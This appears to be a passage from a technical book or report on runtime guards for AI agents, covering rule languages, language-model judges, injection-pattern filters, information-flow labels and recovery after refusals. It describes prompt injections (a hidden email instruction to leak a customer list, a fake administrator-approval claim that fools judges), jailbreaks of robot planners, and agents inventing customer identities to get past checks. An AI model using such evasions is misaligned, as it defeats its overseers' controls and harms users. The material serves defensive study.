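Language models add another difficulty because their output is partly random. An assistant that chose between 10 and 11 by tossing a coin would break the rule as written, although its offers would reveal nothing. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues ask instead whether the offers are statistically independent of the hidden reasons. Their Theorem 4 uses the identical-observation argument to prove that no guard can always determine this correctly from one observed run. An offer of 11 could have come from the coin-tosser or from the assistant that reacts to interviews, and the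 guard has to give the same answer for both.

Comparing many runs helps but never gives certainty. If an assistant offered 11 in every run with an interview and 10 in every run without one, 20 runs would be strong evidence of a leak, since an assistant choosing between 10 and 11 by coin toss would match that pattern only about once in a million attempts. If the offer depended less strongly on the interview, the leak would take many more runs to detect.

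### Nine judges and a live agent

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the two calendar runs one step at a time, in ten versions of the story with three repetitions each. Eight models blocked nothing in these 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but also in one of 30 trials of a harmless comparison case. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, every time. When the researchers showed the models both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

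The judges reasonably approved the single steps, since the user had permitted each one and the judges did not have the second run. The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because software constructed the pair of runs to have exactly this property. It does not show whether real agents leak. In 80 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of leaking this way, which puts the rate for that task below about 4 percent with 95 percent confidence.

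Another experiment in the same paper found frequent failures that a guard can catch. An agent running Qwen3-30B worked on a calendar task in which the user had limited the total amount it could disclose. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made little difference, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total disclosed so far prevented every failure and blocked none of the harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

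The 22 failures are therefore not evidence for the impossibility theorem. The guard that stopped them limits disclosures the way a spending cap limits dollars, and it needs to observe only one run.

Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect a leak through the choice of times: accept false alarms, test the assistant offline on many calendars, or compare runs while it works. None of the six existing guard designs they surveyed compares runs. Preventing the leak is simpler than detecting it. If the part of the assistant that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times, the reasons the user is busy cannot influence the offer. This scope restriction on what the agent may read works without judging the message. It also prevents the assistant from using the reasons to help the user, such as by leaving an hour to travel back from an appointment across town.

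## Can a guard that reads meaning close the gap?

Ana's guard misses the false email and the faulty code change because it records only each call's size, cost and type of destination. Engineers have built guards that use more information. Some compare each call with the calls before it, some use a language model to read the call's content, and some track where the data behind a call came from.

### Rules about calls and their order

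*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to his son Bob, but the agent might pick a different Bob. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and its response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider.

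A programmer has to write each condition as a short function. For example, a household robot's rule against water damage uses a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. The robot stops before pouring water on a laptop because laptops are not on the list. This check takes milliseconds, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

With these rules, the robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, whereas it had carried out 79 percent of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In a separate test with a programming agent, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results don't show how well the rules would catch new hazards. When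 OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules from a few examples, about 96 percent of the tasks its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 percent of the hazardous tasks.

AgentSpec checks a rule when a particular action triggers it, but some violations depend on what happened several calls earlier. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera moved and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The written policy requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step and validates only the final output. Every call looks correct, yet the car's planner receives results based on an unchecked estimate.

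VIGIL records each call's action, arguments, result and place in the order. It then expresses the policy as a condition on this record. For every call e that uses a value x,

there must be an earlier call e′ that validated x.

A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the condition with the record, and VIGIL blocks the call if they contradict each other. A language model translates the written policy into these conditions but does not decide whether to block a call.

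Li and colleagues tested VIGIL and three other guards on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a written policy:

| Guard | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows only listed tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The test favours VIGIL because many of the violations depend on the order of calls. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's overall score was less than half a point above the next best guard's.

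VIGIL's misses came from steps that it couldn't observe. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the policy required between those steps. Both happened inside the script, so VIGIL recorded only one call. Its false alarms came from the translation. In one case, the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a policy about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event. The whole process averaged 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for the translation, which a company could do once and store.

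These rules cover only what someone has written down. VIGIL also checks one run at a time, so it cannot detect leaks like the calendar assistant's.

### Judges and the error frontier

A judge can look for harms that nobody has written a rule against. It reads the proposed call, often with some of the conversation, and gives it a risk score. The guard blocks the call if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a judge rates calls as follows (the figures are made up):

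| Rating | Share of harmful calls | Share of harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70% | 2% |
| Medium risk | 25% | 18% |
| Low risk | 5% | 80% |

A guard that blocks only high-risk calls misses 30 percent of harmful calls and blocks 2 percent of harmless ones. If it also blocks medium-risk calls, it misses only 5 percent of harmful calls but blocks 20 percent of harmless ones, and it would have to block every call to catch all the harmful ones.

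Theorem 2 of Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the general form of this trade-off. Let I be the information available to the guard before a call takes effect. Let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using I can achieve while missing at most a share β of harmful calls. This function is called the error frontier. Allowing fewer misses either raises this lowest false-block rate or leaves it unchanged.

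The best rule compares how common each observation is among harmful and harmless calls:

P(I | harmful) / P(I | harmless).

In the example, this ratio is 70/2 = 35 for a high rating, about 1.4 for a medium one and about 0.06 for a low one. The guard should therefore block calls rated high first, then those rated medium. This rule follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. Ray's theorem applies the lemma to a single decision and assumes that blocking does not change which calls the guard sees.

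No program wrapped around the judge can get below the frontier by processing the same rating differently. A second judge that reads the original text might, because the rating leaves out some of what the text contains. But the text has its own frontier, and no judge that reads only that text can get below it.

More information can lower the frontier if the judge can use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from outside text returned by a tool. A judge that wasn't given the source could only guess. When given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

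Combining several judges can also help. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of judges with different underlying models and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. In tests on changes to cloud infrastructure, a single judge approved 18.5 percent of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3 percent. The panel's median time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. He and Yu tested their own system and left ambiguous cases out of these results.

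If two judges each miss 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and their mistakes are independent, only 3.4 percent of unsafe changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, 18.5 percent still get through. He and Yu warn that language models often make the same mistakes because they share training data and designs. Adding judges can also increase false blocks, because a guard that blocks whenever any judge objects has a false-block rate at least as high as that of any single judge.

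### Twenty-three judges and a certificate

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 the goals of attacks. A judge's score here is how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful instruction riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The 23 judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. The judges saw each instruction alone, without context, so they may perform differently on real tool calls.

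Ray also describes a statistical certificate for judges. The company collects examples of harmful calls and uses them to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate at or below a target δ. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, but future harmful calls must resemble the examples. It also limits only misses, so a guard that blocks every call satisfies it for any target.

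In Ray's test, when the target was to miss at most 5 percent of harmful items, the method set the guard to block everything, whichever judge it used. With a 10 percent target, a guard using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of harmful items but blocked 78 percent of harmless ones. With a 20 percent target, it missed about 14 percent of harmful items, but the statistical uncertainty extended to 26 percent, above the target.

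The sample was too small for the result at 5 percent to show much about the judges. Ray used half of the 35 harmful items, 17 or 18 at a time, to set the threshold. The standard method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution, so even a perfect judge would have an estimated miss rate of at least 1/19, or 5.3 percent. Meeting a 5 percent target without blocking everything requires at least 19 harmful examples. If the target covers a task of 20 calls, the simplest version of the certificate divides it by 20, to 0.25 percent per call, and the company needs at least 399 harmful examples.

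Ray also ran an agent through 949 episodes under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of the calls. The larger judge blocked far fewer calls, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

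### One harmful call in 10,000

Even a much better judge would mostly block harmless calls if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful, and a judge misses 5 percent of harmful calls and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Here is what happens in a million calls:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

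Only 95 of the 10,094 calls the guard blocks are harmful, or about one in 106. For half of its blocks to be correct, its false-block rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. The proportion also depends on how often the agent is attacked. If one call in ten were harmful, about 91 percent of the same guard's blocks would be correct.

A company can send blocked calls to a person instead of refusing them. If its agents make 1,000 calls a day, the person reviews about ten and finds a harmful one about every ten days. That workload is manageable, but a reviewer who approves everything will be right more than 99 percent of the time. A paper by He and Yu argues that reviewing dozens of harmless requests an hour leads to careless approvals, though it did not measure this. Claude Code's users did pay less attention as permission requests increased.

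The error frontier also implies that a human reviewer can help most by using information the judge lacks. A reviewer who reads only the text of a payment request has much the same information as the judge, so a request with a thief's account number and a convincing explanation can mislead both. But a reviewer who phones the supplier can tell apart two payments that look identical to the judge.

### Forty-eight blocked attacks

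*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a guard that reads content without a language model. The guard extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as "../" in a file path or a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. It then applies the company's policies. It can hold a high-risk call for up to five minutes while a person decides whether to allow it.

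Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's own test. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). All six were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack on databases. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, much less than a language model takes to write a reply.

Forty-eight attacks are too few to show that a guard misses almost nothing. If Aegis missed 6 percent of attacks, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of blocking all 48 in a random sample. Yuan and colleagues also based the attacks on documented techniques instead of choosing them at random, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. The test therefore shows that the patterns work on known attacks and take little time to check. The harmless calls give a better estimate of the false alarm rate, which is probably between about 0.4 and 2.6 percent if those calls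 are typical of a company's work.

Aegis looks for personal data that has a recognizable format, such as an email address or a credit card number, so it could miss the email about the tenant's medication. It intercepts calls inside the agent's own software, so it also doesn't check calls that a program makes directly to an API.

### A robot guard with a language model inside

Roboticists face the same difficulty when a language model plans a robot's actions. A distance sensor can stop the robot before it hits someone, but it cannot detect that the robot is about to block an emergency exit. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which combines a second language model with a mechanical check.

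The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". During operation, its language model uses these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write specific restrictions in a formal logic. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against them and replaces the plan if it breaks one. In one trial, someone told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a restriction that kept the robot from driving into them.

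The researchers attacked the robot with prompts designed to make its planner ignore its safety training. Without RoboGuard, the strongest prompts led to unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of simulated trials. RoboGuard reduced that to 2.3 percent, or to 5.2 percent when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking program always enforces the restrictions it receives, so the remaining failures came from the language model, which sometimes wrote the wrong restrictions. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, unsafe plans rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent when the model wrote the restrictions without first reasoning step by step.

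### Text that an attacker can shape

RoboGuard's language model never reads the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to manipulate it. It still relies on the map and would fail if the map were badly corrupted. A judge that reads an agent's calls is more vulnerable to manipulation, because an attacker may have written some of the text it reads, and the agent may have written the rest.

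Ray tested this by adding a short passage to the text of harmful items. The passage claimed that an administrator had already approved the item, but the item's harmful goal stayed the same. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were too uncertain to show an effect.

Such an attack also undermines the certificate. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each of H calls, Ray's bound on the chance of an unsafe episode rises from δ to

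δ + Hη.

With δ at 5 percent and η at 20 percent, the bound is 25 percent for a single call. For five calls, it exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

Judges therefore fail to meet two of the five conditions for a reactive guard. A judge's score estimates the hazard rather than measuring it, and the reading is not independent of the agent or the people trying to control it. The other three conditions don't depend on whether the guard reads meaning. A judge at the enforcement point can still check every call, and an API call can usually wait a few seconds for the check.

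### Labels for untrusted data

A guard can check where text came from without interpreting it. Tether's labels mark files as sensitive or public, but labels can also record whether data came from a trusted source. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how such labels combine. If z is computed from x and y, it is trusted only if both x and y are. The people allowed to read it are

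readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The guard allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it depended entirely on trusted data. It allows a call that sends data if the decision meets that same condition or if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. The guard checks these conditions by comparing labels, so a persuasive email cannot change the result.

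But anything a language model reads can affect everything it writes afterwards. Once it has read one outside email, all its later output counts as untrusted, and the guard would block every payment. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that use such labels, avoid this by dividing the work between two models. The first model plans the task and calls the tools but doesn't read untrusted text. The system stores that text in a variable, which the first model can pass on without seeing its contents. A second model can read the variable but has no tools.

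Suppose Ana asks for a summary of a customer's email, which contains a hidden instruction to send out Ana's customer list. The first model plans to store the email as x, have the second model summarise it as y, and show y to Ana. The hidden instruction may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, so the worst it can do is write a misleading summary. The summary is also labelled untrusted, so, as *SPA* (2026) points out about a similar design, an attacker cannot use the second model to "launder" text into trusted data.

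This restores the independent reading that is lost when a judge is used. *APPA* (2026) describes another such system and states that its label checks hold whatever the language model does. The checks still depend on correct labels and policies, and on trusted software to enforce them.

CaMeL and FIDES both limit what the agent can do. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what a tool returns during the task. An agent using FIDES can choose to read a variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues report that such restrictions have cut the number of tasks agents complete on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these attacks, by up to 30 percent.

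Labels also tend to spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of agents that pass data to one another. In the simulation, an agent that has received sensitive data stays labelled sensitive, so more and more harmless calls face restrictions. Fewer calls were affected when agents communicated directly than when a central agent relayed their messages. The difference was about five percentage points in a 20-call task with four sensitive calls. But no arrangement of agents prevented the spread, so someone still has to decide when to remove a label.

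Kolluri and colleagues let the user make some of these decisions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The user can approve the ten calls one by one, or endorse the email once, which relabels it as trusted. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES. This figure assumes the user approves every request, so it measures workload and not how well the user spots an attack. A user who endorses a malicious email removes the protection from all ten calls.

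Benchmarks may no longer show how much protection the labels add. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that all the models it tested, in CaMeL and in its own system, resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement. The case for labels therefore depends more on their guarantee against untried attacks.

The guarantee covers who can influence an action, not whether the action is a good one. If Ana's agent takes an account number from an email, the guard blocks the payment until Ana checks and endorses the number, whether it belongs to the supplier or a thief. Labels may not help with the faulty code change. If Ana asked for the change and the agent introduced the flaw by mistake, the guard allows it because all the data behind it was trusted.

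## What happens after the guard refuses a call?

A floor robot that stops at the top of the stairs can stay there until someone picks it up, but an agent that stops halfway through a job may do more harm than if it had never started. Suppose Ana's agent handles orders for her shop, and her guard allows it 100 calls a day. For each order, the agent makes one call to charge the customer's card, one to write the order into the shop's database, and one to email a confirmation. The agent uses its 100th call to charge a customer $60, and the guard refuses the 101st, which would have recorded the order. The customer has paid, but Ana doesn't know there is anything to ship.

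The guard applied its rule correctly to both calls. But stopping this agent is safe only between orders, and a call counter doesn't show where one order ends and the next begins.

### Repairing a half-finished job

Ordinary programs also stop halfway when a computer crashes or a connection fails, so programmers already have ways to limit the damage.

The agent may start again the next morning, find no order, and charge the customer a second time. An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique label that a program attaches to a request, such as "payment for basket 812". If the card company receives the same key twice, it returns the first receipt instead of making another charge. The agent can then use that receipt to record the order. The key has to be the same both times, so deriving it from the basket number with ordinary code is safer than having the language model make it up. Services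 may delete old keys after a while, which ends this protection.

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect all together or not at all. If the agent lowers the stock count and writes the order in one transaction, a refusal between the two leaves neither change in place. A transaction can also protect a database while the agent changes its structure in several steps, if the database allows such changes in a transaction. But Ana's database can't undo a charge on the card company's computers.

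To offset an earlier action, the agent has to take a new one, called a compensating action. Here it would be a refund. The customer gets the $60 back, though perhaps days later, and Ana may still owe a fee. The refund is also a call, so a guard that has reached its limit will refuse it along with every other call.

Some actions have no compensating action. If the agent has emailed a customer's medical details to a stranger, it can send an apology, but the stranger has still read them.

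### Holding a payment back

Ana might want a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, such as a record of the order. Ray uses this rule to show what a gate cannot do. The rule is not a safety property, because a run with an unconfirmed payment can always be completed later. The gate must decide as soon as the agent proposes a payment. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed, so it is not transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, so it is not sound.

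A monitor that can hold actions back avoids this choice. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call such a monitor an edit automaton. It can suppress actions that a program attempts and insert actions of its own. In this case, it suppresses the payment while letting the program continue as if the payment had gone through. If the program later confirms, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together; otherwise, the payment is never made.

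Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any rule with the following property, as long as the rule permits the empty run and an algorithm can check finite runs against it. Let P contain the permitted runs, both finite and infinite. For every infinite run σ,

σ ∈ P exactly when σ[..i] ∈ P for infinitely many i.

They call this a renewal property. A permitted run keeps returning to points where the run so far satisfies the policy, and at each of these points the monitor releases the actions it has held back. A forbidden run reaches only finitely many such points, so the monitor releases only the part up to the last one.

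The rule about payments is a renewal property if one confirmation can cover all earlier payments, but not if each payment needs its own confirmation and payments can overlap forever. For example, an agent might pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, and so on. It confirms every payment eventually, but one is always outstanding, so the monitor can never release everything it is holding at once. Releasing each payment together with its confirmation would solve the problem, but it would change the order of the calls, which the theorem does not allow.

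The more serious obstacle is that the agent often needs the result of the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. A monitor can't pretend to send the email, because then no reply will come. Similarly, Ana's agent can't write the card company's receipt number into the order until the company issues one.

Card companies offer a partial solution, which hotels also use for minibar charges. The agent first asks the company to place a $60 hold on the card, then records the order, and finally collects the money. If the guard stops the agent after the first call, the hold eventually expires and the customer pays nothing. If it stops the agent after the second, Ana has an order marked "unpaid", which she can find and fix. This works because the card company itself holds back the payment, so the agent gets a real authorisation number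 to continue with.

### Refusal as new information

Refusing an agent's call doesn't usually change its goal, just as stopping a robot's motors doesn't usually change its planner's goal. Unlike the planner, the agent normally receives an error message and takes it into account when planning its next call. It may correct the call, repeat it, give up, or try to reach the same goal another way.

The first possible response, and the one designers hope for, is that the agent corrects its mistake and completes the task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that tried to change a booking without checking who the customer was. A verifier, which judges each proposed call, rejected the change and gave the reason. The agent apologised, asked for the customer's passport number or email address, and completed the change properly.

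Agents can also get stuck repeating themselves when no call has been refused. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave four tasks to seven older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. In 9 of the 28 runs where the agent wasn't prompted to reflect first, it made the same call at least three times in a row. Llama-3.1 correctly calculated an average profit, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. The sample is tiny, but these runs show why a guard shouldn't rely on the agent to stop by itself. Yu and colleagues propose ending such runs automatically, though they did not test this on a running agent.

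### Did blocked agents find other unsafe routes?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 38 studies, gives the most worrying account of agents working around a refusal. In one experiment it reports, a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes.

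The experiment is the one by Sah and colleagues, and its results do not support that explanation. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has to follow written rules, such as checking a customer's identity. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, worked with and without a verifier. After three rejections in one turn, the system let the agent's last proposal through. The table compares the agents without a verifier to those whose verifier had the written rules, in percent of tasks:

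| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and the verifier never lowered it. The agents' main unsafe shortcut was to invent a customer's details, and they did this even without a guard. In one unguarded run, a customer declined to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted these details, and the agent completed the task.

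The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It refers to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where an audit found invented or unsupported details in 93.7 percent of runs. Yet Sah and colleagues count only three safety rejections for that model there, probably because the verifier could not reliably tell an invented customer number from a real one. They suggest a simple check instead that would refuse any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result.

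The experiment does not show that refusals ruined many tasks. Agents completed 18.7 percent of tasks in runs where the verifier rejected something and no technical error occurred, compared with 21.3 percent in runs with neither a rejection nor an error. Part of that gap may exist because harder tasks attract more rejections. In runs with both, the completion rate was 7.7 percent.

The verifier rarely rejected three proposals in a row. It did so in 28 runs, each time for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. Allowing more attempts would probably have used more tokens with little benefit. Planning and checking together already used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, so an agent with a fixed token budget would reach its limit sooner.

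Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated the experiment. They also suggest why agents might handle refusals badly, though no study in their survey has tested this explanation. A model's training may have included few refusals, so each one puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and those mistakes lead to even less familiar situations. In the theory of learning by imitation, an error rate of ε per step can then lead to on the order of T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of Tε. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that is about 4 mistakes instead of 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

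### Testing with the guard switched on

Comparing the same task with and without a guard is a more direct way to find out whether refusals create new harm. Ray did this for 389 combinations of a task and a planted malicious instruction. The guards were two language-model judges, not caps:

| Judge | Attack succeeded only without the guard | Attack succeeded only with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 34 | 5 |
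| 7 billion parameters | 29 | 22 |

If a guard only removed attacks, the last column would contain only zeros. Ray concludes that refusing one call sometimes led the agent into a different attack later, but chance may explain some of these cases. When Ray ran the unguarded agent twice on the same tasks, 45 attacks succeeded the first time and 38 the second, although the settings were meant to keep its behaviour constant. The five cases with the smaller judge, in particular, are weak evidence that refusals cause attacks.

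Ray also proves that tests without a guard can't show what an agent will do after a guard blocks a call. Consider two agents whose first call is harmful with probability q. If a guard allows that call, both agents then do something harmless. If a guard blocks it, the first agent still does something harmless, but the second proposes a new call that is harmful with probability p. Records of unguarded behaviour are therefore identical for both agents. The judge's error rates are also identical, because it gives every call the same score.

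To rule out harm completely, a guard has to block the first call of either agent. With the second agent, it also has to block the next call. The average number of harmless calls it blocks is therefore

1 − q for the first agent and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for the second.

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.2, these come to 0.9 and 1.7. Safety means giving up almost twice as much with the second agent, and no amount of data from unguarded runs would reveal this difference.

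A guard can do better if it remembers what it has refused. In another of Ray's invented examples, an agent whose suspicious call has just been blocked is much more likely to try something harmful next, even though the judge gives its next call a low score. With the chance of harm held to 5 percent, a guard with complete memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless calls per run, compared with 0.86 for a guard that used only the current score and the step number.

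These results are about error rates. A spending cap still holds however the agent responds to a refusal, but the cap doesn't limit what the agent does next with its other permissions. A company can find out what the agent will do only by running it with the cap in place.

### Using the guard to stop the agent

A guard that stops an agent at a limit also gives an attacker a way to stop it. Anyone can halt a delivery robot by standing in front of it. Similarly, an attacker who can make an agent spend money can use up its budget so that the guard stops it.

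Suppose Ana's agent also answers customers' questions, at about 10 cents per conversation, and has a cap of $50 a day, which normally covers 500 conversations. An attacker who raises the cost to $1 per conversation by pasting in long documents needs only 50 conversations to shut the service down until the next day. The cap limits Ana's loss to $50, but her other customers get no answers. If the same budget covers order handling, the shutdown may also leave some orders half finished.

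Separate budgets make this harder. With a limit of 50 cents per customer, the attacker needs at least 100 accounts to use up the $50. Ana can also budget for orders and questions separately, so that a flood of questions can't stop an order. The recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* similarly sets tokens aside for unfinished subtasks.

If a rule halts an agent after repeated refusals, an attacker who can plant text that provokes forbidden calls can trigger the halt on purpose. Ending only the affected task and passing it to a person is therefore safer than shutting down the whole agent.

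### Reserving enough to finish or undo

The simplest way to avoid Ana's missing order is to refuse the charge instead of the record. The guard already reserves money for one call at a time, and it can do the same for a group of calls that belong together. Let S, R and B now count the calls used, reserved and allowed, and let f and u be the most calls that the group needs to finish and to undo. The guard lets the agent start only if

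S + R + f + u ≤ B.

An order needs three calls to finish and one more for a possible refund. If the agent has already used 199 calls when it tries to charge the customer, the order could bring the total to 203, which is over the limit of 200. The guard refuses the charge, and the customer keeps the $60. The last order of the day can start after at most 196 calls, so when no other work is in progress, the reserve leaves at most three calls unused.

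A trusted program has to define the group, because an agent that could define its own might claim a large reserve and spend it on something else. The guard should also let only the listed calls use the reserve, such as those that record or refund this particular payment. The guard may refuse a call for reasons other than budget, so it should check the permissions for every call in the group before it allows the first. If a judge reviews the calls, it should also see the whole group then, except for details that don't exist yet, such as the receipt number.

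The reserve doesn't help if the database is down or the card company rejects the refund. The agent then needs a way to hand Ana the order and a list of the calls that succeeded. The agent should send the confirmation email last, because that is the only step it can't undo.

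## Are minimal guards worth having if they miss the worst harms?

Ana's shop now has a spending cap, a limit on which files her agent can change, and a reserve of calls for finishing orders. None of these would stop an email telling her customers to pay into a thief's bank account, or a three-line code change that exposes every order. Those could easily be the most expensive mistakes her agent makes. The guards also take time to set up and sometimes block good calls, so she might reasonably ask whether they are worth the trouble.

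### What the guards offer

The basic argument for a cap is that it replaces an open-ended loss with a known one. Khan makes this argument about agents' running costs. Anyone can test whether a cap holds by setting it low and trying to exceed it with several calls at once. Khan's guard held in such tests, while five common limits did not. But a $500 cap on Ana's API charges doesn't limit what her customers can lose.

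A cap also holds when someone deceives the model. The tests in *Bounded Autonomy* support this, because token budgets saved the most under the most expensive attack. A counter adds up amounts regardless of the accompanying text, whereas a false claim of approval made most of the judges Ray tested miss more harmful items. Still, a deceived agent can spend everything the cap allows and misuse every permission it has.

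Simple guards also take little work to write and are easy to audit. Khan's counter, for example, is four lines long. A practical test is whether someone who didn't write the guard can read all of it and correctly predict its output for a list of sample calls, which nobody can do with a language model.

Finally, a limit allows time for slower checks, such as a person reading the logs. Suppose Ana's agent can spend $50 a day, and she checks its spending on Friday afternoon and again on Monday morning. A loop that starts on Friday evening can spend at most $200 before she notices, because it runs on four calendar days. If she can afford to lose $200, the cap is low enough for how often she checks. But the cap gives her no time to catch harm done by a single call.

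### An illustrative year

Whether these benefits justify the cost depends on how often each kind of accident happens and how much it costs. Here is a year at an imaginary company with a $500 spending cap and scope limits that put half of the data an agent might delete out of its reach:

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss without guards | Expected loss without guards | Loss with guards | Expected loss with guards |
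|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Deletion | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Harmful disclosure | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $14,000 | | $11,050 |

The expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost. The guards reduce it by $2,950 a year, so they are worth having if their setup, upkeep and interruptions cost less than that. If these cost $1,000, the company comes out $1,950 ahead. But about 79 percent of the expected loss remains, mostly from the disclosure, which the guards don't affect.

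The guards reduce the chance of a bad year more than they reduce the average annual loss. If the three events are independent, the chance of losing more than $10,000 in a year falls from about 12 percent to 2.5 percent, because the most likely accident now costs only $500. The chance of losing $2 million stays at 0.5 percent. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the company, the guards reduce its losses in ordinary years but don't make it more likely to survive.

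### Limits on automated trading

Stock trading is the closest precedent for software that acts at machine speed with other people's money. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5).

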